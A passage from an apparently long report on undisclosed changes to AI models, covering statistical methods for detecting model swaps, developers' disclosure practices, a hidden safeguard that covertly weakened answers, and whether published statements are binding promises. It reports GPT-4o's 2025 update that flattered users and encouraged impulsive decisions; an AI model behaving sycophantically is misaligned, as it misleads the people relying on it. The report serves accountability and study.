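If few of the shuffled splits produce a distance as large as the real one, the method reports a change. To test it, the researchers altered five small models in known ways. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Log probability tracking scored 0.915, and hourly monitoring with it would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Of the two methods they compared it with, one scored 0.878 and would cost $332 a year, and the other scored 0.670 and would cost $146.

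The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a change few users would notice. Its main weakness is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities it requires. It can also miss changes that affect only later parts of an answer, such as a setting that makes the model stop sooner.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that detects changes to a model without needing its token probabilities. B3IT uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most likely token. A small change to the model won't show in its output if one token is far ahead, but even a tiny change can alter which token it picks when two are nearly tied.

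The researchers send many short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different first tokens. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. For later checks, they send five of the prompts three times each and compare the replies with the reference. After a change, the model often gives only one of the two first tokens it gave before.

Using several prompts matters because an unchanged model can also give one token three times in a row. If two tokens are equally likely, this happens 25% of the time for a single prompt, but only about one time in a thousand for all five prompts at once.

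B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the best competing method that used only text scored 0.61 at that price. The researchers checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One was a redirect from a Mistral model to a newer, larger one, which the hosting company Together AI confirmed in its changelog. The researchers found suitable prompts on only 78% of the endpoints they searched, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

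**Text scored by the original model.** Both of these methods compare a service with its own past. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, ask whether a host is serving the model it advertises or secretly sending some requests to a cheaper one. Their method needs a copy of the advertised model's weights:

1. Send 200 different prompts to the host and save the answers.
2. Run the advertised model locally and calculate how surprising each answer is to it, compared with the answers it would normally give.
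3. Find the temperature at which these surprise scores average out to zero. This allows for hosts that use different but legitimate settings.
4. Count the answers that remain extremely surprising, with a score above 3.
5. Report a substitution if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce. The researchers find this limit by running the model themselves with 16 to 19 different configurations.

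The method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest. When a host replaced 10% of answers, the method detected the change at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

Mei and colleagues had much less success when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long answers, they detected the older release at most 7% of the time, even when it handled a quarter of the requests. Outsiders also can't use the method on Claude or OpenAI's closed models, because they don't have the weights.

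API-TAIL is designed to ignore many changes in settings, so a host could pass even though its answers had shifted. Log probability tracking and B3IT are meant to react to any lasting change, so an alarm from either one doesn't show that the host swapped the model.

### What detection cannot show

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change. In the B3IT study, the outputs showed that something had changed at Together AI, but the researchers needed the changelog to learn what. They suspect that two other hosts made a similar swap of one DeepSeek model for another, because the changes detected there came around the time of another redirect at Together AI, but they had no confirmation from either host.

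The model name returned with an answer doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has changed. In 2026 Facchini recorded this name for every call, and it always matched the one requested. Yet Claude Fable 5.1's elite-university premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under the same name. Abraham and Bucknall point out that fixing the random seed (a number that makes sampling repeatable) or setting the temperature to zero reduces variation within a snapshot but doesn't guarantee that the developer is still serving that snapshot.

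Comparisons can sometimes narrow down which layer changed. If answers get worse in a developer's app but not through its API, with the same model, prompt and settings, the app is the likely source. If an open-weight model changes at one host but not at others, the host is more likely than the original developer to have caused the change. But customers usually can't tell a new classifier from a new routing rule or a different numerical precision, because all three can alter the same answers.

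Intent is even harder to infer. A host that quietly switches to a cheaper model can produce the same statistical trace as one that sends requests to the wrong server by mistake. API-TAIL flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, likely because the host added its own system prompt, which it openly documented. To learn whether a change was deliberate, an outsider needs evidence from inside the company, such as deployment records or an account like the one Anthropic published of its 2025 bugs.

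## What counts as undisclosed

Outside tests can show that a model has changed but rarely why, so customers depend on what the developer tells them. A developer can truthfully say it disclosed a change whether it put a message next to the affected answer or mentioned the change once in a document of several hundred pages. In scoring companies, Abraham and Bucknall count a change as silent unless the developer links it to a specific named version and an effective date. Their test concerns what the developer published, but for the people affected, it also matters whether they were likely to see the notice and could do anything about it.

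### From a notice to nothing

A notice at the moment of use reaches the person affected. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers move a request in Anthropic's own apps to an Opus model, the user sees a message about the switch, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. On the API, Anthropic returns the reason for a refusal in machine-readable form. Someone who receives either notice can rephrase the question, try a competitor's model or report a mistake. But if a company has built a product on the API, the reason goes to the company, and the product's users see it only if the company passes it on.

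Anyone can read a specific changelog entry, even before they encounter the change, but they have to look for it. An entry in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the Gemini app, dated September 25, 2025, describes a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that used more headers, lists and tables and was better at interpreting images. A user who disliked the tables could learn that Google had added them on purpose and ask for plain paragraphs. Google published the entry as the new version became available, so nobody could use it to prepare.

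Readers of a vague release note, such as one that lists only general improvements, learn that something changed and roughly when. A company that keeps a set of test prompts can then rerun them, but someone who uses a chatbot to plan lessons has no such tests and learns almost nothing.

A passage deep in a long document is public too, but most users will hear of it only if a researcher or journalist finds and publicizes it. Users can then complain or stop using the product, as long as the passage clearly states what the developer is doing and to whom.

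An explanation published after complaints comes too late to prevent the harm, though it can be the most informative kind of disclosure. Anthropic's account of the 2026 drop in Claude Code's quality gave causes and dates, so customers could work out which sessions to recheck. But a developer has little reason to write such an account until many people have noticed a problem, and it may never explain a change that hurts only a few customers.

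If the developer publishes nothing, customers can rely only on their own tests. Some will assume the fault is theirs and rewrite prompts that were fine.

### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but has more safeguards against misuse. In its launch post, Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It then described classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Requests that these classifiers caught would go to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

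The launch post left out another new safeguard, which Anthropic described on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered requests aimed at developing frontier (the most advanced) language models, including requests to design machine-learning chips or build systems that train a model across many computers. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a blog post from the next day, reproduces the original passage in full.

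Anthropic said it might alter the prompt, add steering vectors (sets of numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning (adjusting the model's behaviour by training only a small number of weights). It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

In the same passage, Anthropic said it wanted the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but it expected some customers to ignore them. It did not explain in the card why the safeguard had to be hidden. It gave a reason only after the backlash, arguing that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a hidden one can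 be narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

Critics objected within hours, for different reasons. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, even if they frustrated users. But he described a model that gets less intelligent "without notifying me" as "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to move AI research requests to a weaker model.

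The programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected both to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" and to its doing so in order to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, cared more about who could use the model. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it, so that the leading company would gain no further advantage from its lead. He wrote that doing the reverse would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Howard did not want to slow development, but was pointing out that the policy did not serve its stated purpose.

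Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy, which he called "secret sabotage", strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologized in a statement, saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Anthropic would now send requests caught by the safeguard to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, as it already did for cybersecurity and biology. On the API, it would return a reason for the refusal.

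This resolved the complaint about secrecy and was almost exactly what Lambert had suggested, but Howard's argument applies equally to an open refusal. Willison (2026) welcomed the end of the invisible safeguard but wrote that dropping the restriction altogether would be much better.

Anthropic warned that once the safeguard was visible, users might see more false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifiers catch by mistake. One reader who commented on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already triggered the new version while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. Opus 4.8 took over, and its work was good enough that the reader noticed only because a message announced the switch. The original safeguard would have shown no message, so the reader could not have reported the mistake. As the blog post points out, Anthropic would then have lost the complaints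 that had helped it make earlier classifiers more accurate.

On June 11, Anthropic amended the system card and recorded the changes in a log on its second page. There, Anthropic lists the sections it rewrote and explains that an earlier version of the card described an earlier version of the safeguard. The entry is specific and dated, which changelog entries often are not. But it omits the fact that the earlier safeguard was hidden, and the 0.03% estimate no longer appears in its original section. Readers of the current card can learn that Anthropic replaced the safeguard, but they need the copies of the earlier version in blog posts to learn exactly what Anthropic had planned.

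### A public policy with a hidden effect

Anthropic disclosed the policy on the day of release. Anyone could read which subjects the safeguard covered, how it might work, roughly how often it would apply, and that users would not see it. Critics could force a reversal in two days only because Anthropic had published these details. The launch post was much less informative. It listed the new safeguards but left this one out, and the notices it promised did not cover it. Anthropic referred readers to the system card, but for its "wider suite of safeguards", which suggests older protections more than a new one.

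Anthropic hid the policy's effect on any particular answer. A researcher who got poor advice about training a model could not tell whether the question was hard for Fable 5 or Anthropic had weakened the reply. A researcher who knew about the policy could respond only by using a different model for all work near the restricted subjects, which would often have been unnecessary because the safeguard might never have applied to that work.

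This is why the small share of affected traffic was less reassuring than it looked. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who was broadly sympathetic to Anthropic, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that if 3% of queries and a tenth or more of organizations came under suspicion, the harm would be far greater than from openly downgrading 0.3% of requests. That 0.3% is ten times the share Anthropic had planned to affect. His figures for suspicion are illustrative, not measured. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes the same effect among AI safety researchers, who could not tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard and were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

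Mowshowitz also offered a partial defense, writing that every AI company suppresses some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. That is true, but training usually affects a model's answers in general, and the developer may not know which ones changed. Fable 5's safeguard became active for particular requests, so Anthropic's system had to identify them, and Anthropic could have told the user each time, as it did for biology.

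Even so, the original safeguard was not a silent update, because it was part of Fable 5 from the first day. The public never had an earlier Fable 5 with better answers, so the methods that compare a service with its own past would not have detected the safeguard. A general quality test would probably have missed it too. If 0.03% of requests are affected, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them.

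The safeguard could easily have led to silent updates later, because Anthropic planned to keep refining how it detected the restricted requests. If it had widened the range of subjects without saying so, more answers would have become worse under the same model name, and no one could have learned from the card's original passage when that happened. The reversal changed a model already in use, but Anthropic announced it, described it and gave a date.

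### The Gemini app in August 2026

Google's Gemini app may have had a vague release note, though the evidence is weak. Google's release notes usually explain each change under the headings "What" and "Why". For example, the July 21, 2026 entry introduces a new model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and explains how to select it. The complaint about August concerns a shorter note that came with a new version of the phone app.

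The main account is an unsigned blog post, The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026). It dates the new version to around August 26 and quotes the note as mentioning only "the latest advances from our models". Users reported that Gemini was now refusing harmless requests, such as fiction that mentioned blood and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. According to MWM, an app-tracking site cited in the post, the app's rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

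There are reasons to doubt that this version caused the refusals. Israel Hayom's *Is Google deliberately dumbing down Gemini* (2026) reported complaints about tighter safety systems on August 6, almost three weeks earlier. Developers also reported blocked answers in AI Studio, a Google service that doesn't run on the phone app. Companies usually run such filters on their own servers, so Google could have tightened them without releasing a new app. Google also launched another model that month, Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to its *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), and a new model may refuse different requests. The blog's dates are also inconsistent. The post appeared on September 8, but it dates one user's report on 26 tests of the filters to August 9 in one passage and September 9 in another.

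If Google did tighten the filters in that version, the quoted note did not disclose it. Readers could learn from the note that the models had changed, but had no reason to expect more refusals. They also could do little about the refusals, since the app lacks the safety settings that AI Studio offers. Google was more specific about its new features. On August 26 it named the features it was adding to Gemini Live, its voice assistant, the technology site Thurrott (2026) reported. If Google instead changed the filters on its servers at some other time, the app's note is irrelevant, and whether the change was disclosed depends on whether Google announced it elsewhere.

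### How much companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall compared companies' practices more systematically in their Silent Updates Scorecard. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

One rater answered 29 questions about each developer, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The questions covered topics such as version names, changelogs, withdrawals and safety tests, and four more applied to hosts. The rater saved a link, a date and the exact passage behind each score, for a total of more than 270 pieces of evidence. If a page was unclear or had changed, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. If no developer met a criterion, Abraham and Bucknall searched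 for a counterexample before reporting a zero.

Developers scored 16.4 points out of 37 on average. OpenAI had the most, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere had 22 but a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI, because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual counts are more informative than the totals:

| Practice | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 of 9 |
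| Maintains a changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models under its terms | 3 of 9 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Offers a changelog that software can read | 2 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
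| Identifies the exact snapshot it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match an API answer to a safety report | 0 of 9 |
| Includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers | 1 of 7 |
| Discloses which snapshot its chatbot is using | 0 of 7 |

Most developers have somewhere to announce a change to a safety filter, but only two clearly use it for that purpose. Chatbot users are worse off than API customers, since none of the seven developers with a chatbot discloses the exact version behind it. Anthropic is the only developer that identifies the snapshot it tested, but it gets partial credit because it reports some results on dangerous capabilities as the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those figures therefore don't all describe the model that customers use.

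Abraham and Bucknall argue that developers could do better, because some hosts already do. Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code calculated from the deployment's contents that changes when they do. Testers can record the code and use it to request the same version later, although they must still trust Replicate to run that version.

Abraham and Bucknall had a coauthor check whether the evidence supported the scores, but nobody scored the companies a second time independently, so it isn't known how often two raters would disagree. A low score also doesn't show that a company made silent updates. Researchers would need a record of all the changes to find out what share went unannounced, and only the companies have one. The scorecard also doesn't cover whether users can tell when a safeguard has weakened a particular answer, so Anthropic could have kept Fable 5's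 original safeguard without losing a point.

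## Which published statements are commitments

An unannounced change to a model breaks a commitment only if the developer had made one. Most sentences in a developer's documents report test results, express hopes for the model or tell customers what they may not do, so they don't bind the developer to do anything. Whether a sentence is a commitment depends on its wording and on whether the developer controls the outcome. For example, a developer can decide when to announce an update but can only influence what a model will answer.

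### From description to promise

Suppose a developer publishes these five sentences about one model:

- "The model scored 82% on our medical test in March" is a description. If the developer reported the result honestly, no later update can make it false.
- "The next version will probably make fewer mistakes" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone having done wrong.
- "We want the model to admit when it is unsure" is an aim. The developer can hold it sincerely and still miss it.
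- "Customers may not use the model to write malware" is a rule for customers.
- "We will announce every update a week in advance" is a promise, and one unannounced update breaks it.

In *A simple theory of promising*, the philosopher David Owens (2006) distinguishes what predictions, announced decisions and promises oblige a speaker to do. He imagines an activist who has hired a coach to take people to a demonstration and wants to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. If the friend predicts that he will come, or announces that he has decided to, he must be sincere, have reasonable grounds and warn the activist if he changes his mind. He is obliged to go only if he promises to.

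A developer has these weaker duties even when it has promised nothing. If it forecasts that an update won't affect the model's coding and then finds that the forecast was wrong, it should warn its customers. Saying nothing would wrong them, but it wouldn't break a promise.

### Assurance or intention

Philosophers disagree about what turns a statement into a promise. T. M. Scanlon bases the obligation on the assurance that the speaker gives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out his rule, Principle F, which has four main conditions when applied to a developer and a customer:

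1. The developer deliberately leads the customer to expect that it will do something.
2. It knows that the customer wants to be sure of this.
3. It acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. Each side knows these things about the other.

Under Scanlon's Principle F, the developer must then do what it said, unless the customer agrees to release it or it has a special justification. This applies even if the customer hasn't spent money or changed any plans. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out that Scanlon's other principles about misleading people let a speaker give a warning or pay compensation instead.

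Owens holds that a promise also requires an intention to take on an obligation, so nobody can promise by accident. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed. He argued that behaving in a way that others can reasonably take as showing such an intention is enough. Owens replies with the case of a man who goes through a wedding ceremony believing it is a rehearsal and his former girlfriend is standing in for his fiancée. He has behaved like someone making a vow, but surely he may still marry his fiancée the next day.

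Owens thinks a speaker can also opt out of promising. The friend could say that he has decided to come and that the activist should plan on it, but that he isn't promising. The activist could still sensibly keep him a seat, but the friend would have no obligation to go. Owens sees this as a problem for theories like Scanlon's, because the disclaimer removes the obligation but not the expectation. However, a disclaimer doesn't remove the duties of honesty and timely warning. A developer that writes "we may change this at any time" hasn't made a promise, but it still must not mislead people about what it is doing now.

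Each theory has a weakness when the speaker is a company. Under Scanlon's theory, a developer would seem to owe nothing once it has broken its word so often that nobody believes it, since it no longer gives anyone an assurance. Under Owens's, a developer could later deny that it meant to bind itself. Outsiders can't see what hundreds of employees intended, so in practice they have to judge from the words and the circumstances, much as Atiyah proposed.

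### The European Union's test

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) has a test that depends less on states of mind. Under Article 6(2)(b), a company can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in a code of conduct. The commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm" and "capable of being verified", and the company must have indicated that the code binds it when marketing or selling its product. The breach must also be likely to change the average consumer's decision about buying, keeping or giving up the product.

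The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, for companies that undertake to follow it. A joint pledge by several AI developers fits this definition easily. One company's own policy may fit too, because a single company can be the owner of a code, but the definition doesn't settle the point. The European Union has since amended the directive to cover digital services explicitly, but the directive still protects only consumers, not businesses that buy API access.

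The European test's requirement that a company say it is bound resembles Owens's theory, while the test's concern with the effect on consumers' decisions is closer to Scanlon's. Neither philosopher requires a promise to be verifiable. Someone who promises to keep a secret is bound even if nobody could ever find out that they told it. But customers can't hold a developer to a commitment they can't check, so the European test is useful well beyond the cases the directive covers.

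### System cards

System cards are mostly descriptions. If OpenAI changed GPT-5 in October, the scores in the August card would still be true of the version OpenAI tested. But developers publish cards for others, including regulators and researchers, to rely on.

That reliance doesn't turn the scores into a promise to keep the model unchanged. Under Principle F, the developer would have to aim to assure readers about its future conduct, and a report of past tests doesn't do that. OpenAI also hasn't said that it will publish a new card with every update. In its blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI says that it describes its safety testing in system cards "for big new launches", which leaves out routine updates.

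Statements about safeguards are harder to classify. Suppose a developer writes in a card, "We screen every request for help with biological weapons." Readers will assume that the screening will continue until the developer says otherwise. If the developer quietly stopped screening a month later, Scanlon's theory would give some support to calling that a broken promise, since the developer had wanted to reassure the public. On Owens's theory, the developer had described its practice without promising to continue it, but was wrong to stop without warning. The silence is wrong on both theories, and a developer can avoid the problem by correcting the card. Anthropic did this when it replaced Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. According to Abraham and Bucknall, xAI corrected an error in its earlier reporting in its card for Grok 4.1.

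A description can be false when a developer publishes it. For example, Anthropic states in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. That statement would be false if Anthropic had used an earlier version. Outsiders would struggle to discover the error, because they can't match an API answer to a safety report.

### Usage policies

Most sentences in a usage policy bind the customer, so a developer doesn't break its policy just because its model answers a forbidden request. If someone uses Claude for a purpose that Anthropic forbids, the customer has broken the rule. A list of forbidden uses also doesn't oblige a developer to serve every other request. When Gemini refused to write harmless fiction in August 2026, users therefore couldn't show that Google had broken its usage policy, even if a new filter caused the refusals.

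A developer usually has a right to enforce its terms of use, but no duty to do so. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025 under a clause against building competing products. If Anthropic had overlooked the matter, OpenAI's other competitors could not have accused it of breaking a promise. A developer that published a ban it never meant to enforce would be misleading the public, but the fault would again be insincerity rather than a broken promise.

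The developer's own obligations are in sentences about what it will do. A promise to hear appeals from banned customers, or to give notice before adding new rules, is a commitment that a customer can check. These commitments cover how the developer handles accounts and rules, and reveal little about how a model will behave. Because a policy applies to the whole service, a customer also can't use it to show that a particular version should have stayed the same.

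### Behaviour specifications

The Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution consist mostly of aims. OpenAI describes the Spec in its release notes as outlining "intended model behavior", and it wrote in the May 2025 post that the Spec shows "what we're aiming for".

Another of Owens's examples helps explain why such statements are rarely promises. A man tells an acquaintance that he won't be at a party because his doctor has said a vaccine will keep him in bed. If the doctor is wrong, the man is free to go, though perhaps he should warn the acquaintance. He passed on information about his health without committing himself to staying away. A developer has more control over its model than this man has over his health, but it can't determine every answer through training. It can promise to test a model or withdraw it, but it would be rash to promise that the model will never flatter anyone.

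The Model Spec does contain firmer rules. In September 2025, OpenAI gave the highest level of authority to a group of "root" rules, which neither the businesses that build on its models nor their users can override in any conversation. This ban on overrides governs which instructions a model should obey, so a model that breaks it has failed to behave as OpenAI intended. OpenAI itself would contradict the ban if it chose to sell a customer a setting that switched the root rules off.

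A failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a test case for whether missing a published aim counts as a breach. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. It made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that this clearly went against the company's Model Spec, which has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). OpenAI agreed that the Spec discourages sycophancy.

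Adler was right about the conflict, but OpenAI had failed to reach an aim rather than broken a promise, because it had not promised that GPT-4o would never flatter. There is better evidence that it pursued the aim carelessly. Its pre-launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it went ahead although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It had also begun to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Still, it began a full rollback on April 28, which suggests that it took the aim seriously. If it had knowingly trained the model to flatter people while leaving that section of the Spec in place, it would have contradicted its own published intention.

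### Google's late model card

Developers have also promised to publish model cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google still hadn't published a model card and that critics saw this as a violation of its public commitments. Google published one on April 16. According to a timeline in PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, the card did not mention external testing until April 28, when Google added a reference to external testers without naming them.

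Sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at an international summit in 2024 (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The letter was organized by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) quotes one signatory, Lord Browne, warning of a dangerous race if companies like Google "treat these commitments as optional".

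The wording of Google's pledges only partly supports the critics. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies committed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". In the 2024 document, they committed to "publicly report model or system capabilities". Both are promises, and anyone can check whether a report exists, but neither passage sets a deadline. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), PauseAI itself concluded that Google had violated the "spirit" of a commitment, and the letter asked the company to publish a specific timeline. The signatories would have had less need to ask for a timeline if the original pledge had contained one.

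A promise without a date still doesn't allow unlimited delay. People need a safety report when they are deciding whether to use a model, and by April 16 the public had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for about three weeks. Google could answer that it had labeled the March version experimental, but PauseAI describes the later preview version as essentially the same model. Google kept its promise to publish a report, but the delay defeated part of the report's purpose. The charge that Google broke a commitment to publish on time is weaker, because it had never clearly made one. The White House pledge also covered only new models, so it would not have required a report on a silent update to an old one.

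### OpenAI's promise to announce updates

After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, OpenAI made a promise that covered updates. Its release note for the April version had mentioned better timing in saving memories and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. In its May 2 post, OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its notes had contained too little information. It then wrote, "Going forward, we'll proactively communicate about the updates we're making", and said this applied to the models in ChatGPT and included subtle changes.

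This statement has most features of a promise under either theory. OpenAI was apologizing to users who wanted to know that the problem would not happen again, and it said what it would do without attaching conditions. Willison (2025) took the statement as an assurance, writing that "we are finally going to get release notes". But near the end of the same post, OpenAI wrote more cautiously that it would "try to communicate even subtle changes" that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT.

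The two sentences differ in scope as well as strength. The firm one covers updates to models, while the cautious one covers any change that meaningfully affects people's use of ChatGPT, which would include changes to the system around the models. A critic who accuses OpenAI of breaking its word over a change to that system would need a sentence as firm as the first and as broad as the second, but OpenAI never wrote one.

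Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI made an explicit promise: "we commit to blocking launches" based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions. This promise does poorly on the European test because OpenAI didn't specify how bad the signs would have to be, and outsiders can't see its internal discussions. Outsiders can check the pledge to communicate more easily, by comparing the changes they notice with the ones OpenAI announces.

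### Routing sensitive chats

Four months later, OpenAI began moving some conversations from the user's chosen model to a different one. It had announced the plan on September 2 in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), writing that it would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations" to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering), "regardless of which model a person first selected". Its example was a conversation in which the system detected signs of acute distress. It gave no starting date.

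Later that month, paying subscribers complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". They could not turn the routing off, and it wasn't clear when a switch had happened (Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that OpenAI had started testing the system, that it switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, September 28, 2025). He described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder read as broader than the acute distress in the earlier post.

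OpenAI's model release notes have entries for September 12, 15 and 23, but none for the start of the routing. The notes first mention the routing on October 3, when OpenAI announced that it would send these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant. According to help text that a user quoted in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, OpenAI later showed a "Used GPT-5" note under some of the affected replies, which gave people the information they had lacked in September.

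OpenAI kept its pledge in part. Before users complained, it said in a September 2 post that ChatGPT might override their choice of model. The post referred to sensitive conversations generally and gave acute distress as an example, so the wider trigger didn't contradict it. But the post gave no start date, so a user whose conversation changed on a particular day in September could not tell from it whether the routing had begun. The start was therefore unannounced by Abraham and Bucknall's standard, which requires an effective date.

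Whether this broke a promise depends mainly on how the two sentences differ. Routing changes which model answers and can leave every model unchanged, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that its firm promise about model updates didn't apply. The cautious sentence did apply, and OpenAI made some effort to meet it. The evidence that OpenAI communicated poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that it broke a promise.

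Another promise in the same paragraph of the May post applies more closely to the routing. OpenAI said its announcements of incremental updates to ChatGPT would "now include an explanation of known limitations". Neither the September 2 post nor the October 3 entry explains any limitation of the routing, such as how often it might catch harmless messages. OpenAI could say that it knew of none yet, or that the first post was only a preview, but anyone who had read the May promise would have expected at least a sentence about limitations.

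Two changes that drew less attention are better tests of the promise to announce updates. On June 6, 2025, OpenAI reported that it was withdrawing a version of o4-mini after its automated monitoring found an increase in flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The release notes have no entry for the original deployment, so readers of the notes learned of the new version only when OpenAI removed it. The deployment changed the model itself, and unless OpenAI announced it elsewhere, the company broke its firm promise about a month after making it.

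On January 10, 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers at two of its settings in ChatGPT. The release notes first mention this under February 4. OpenAI might again say that the model was the same, because the change was to a setting, but users had chosen these settings to control how much the model thought. A report 25 days after the change is also hard to describe as proactive.

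The following table sorts the main statements by what they commit the developer to and what would contradict them.

| Document or pledge | Kind of statement | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| System card: test results | Description of a version at a given time | The developer misreported the results or tested a different version |
| System card: current safeguards | Description that readers expect to stay true until corrected | The safeguard was missing at release; removing it later without a correction misleads readers |
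| Usage policy: forbidden uses | Rule for customers | A customer breaks it; a model's refusal or mistake does not |
| Usage policy: appeals or notice of new rules | Promise, if the developer says that it will provide them | The developer refuses to hear an appeal or gives no notice |
| Behaviour specification: intended behaviour | Aim | The developer knowingly trains the model to do the opposite; one bad answer does not |
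| Behaviour specification: root rules | Firm rule for the model | The developer gives a customer a way to switch them off |
| Google's pledge to publish safety reports | Promise without a deadline | Google publishes no report, or delays it until it has lost its purpose |
| OpenAI's "we'll proactively communicate" | Promise about updates to models in ChatGPT | OpenAI updates a model and announces it only afterwards or not at all |
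| OpenAI's "We'll try to communicate" | Aim covering any meaningful change to ChatGPT | OpenAI makes no real effort to announce such changes |
| OpenAI's "we commit to blocking launches" | Promise that outsiders can't easily check | Internal records show that OpenAI ignored serious warning signs |

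## Version names and deprecation notices

Developers come closest to a definite promise when they state which model a name will keep referring to and how long they will wait before withdrawing a model. They control both. OpenAI, for example, decides whether the name `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` still leads to GPT-4.1 and when it stops working.

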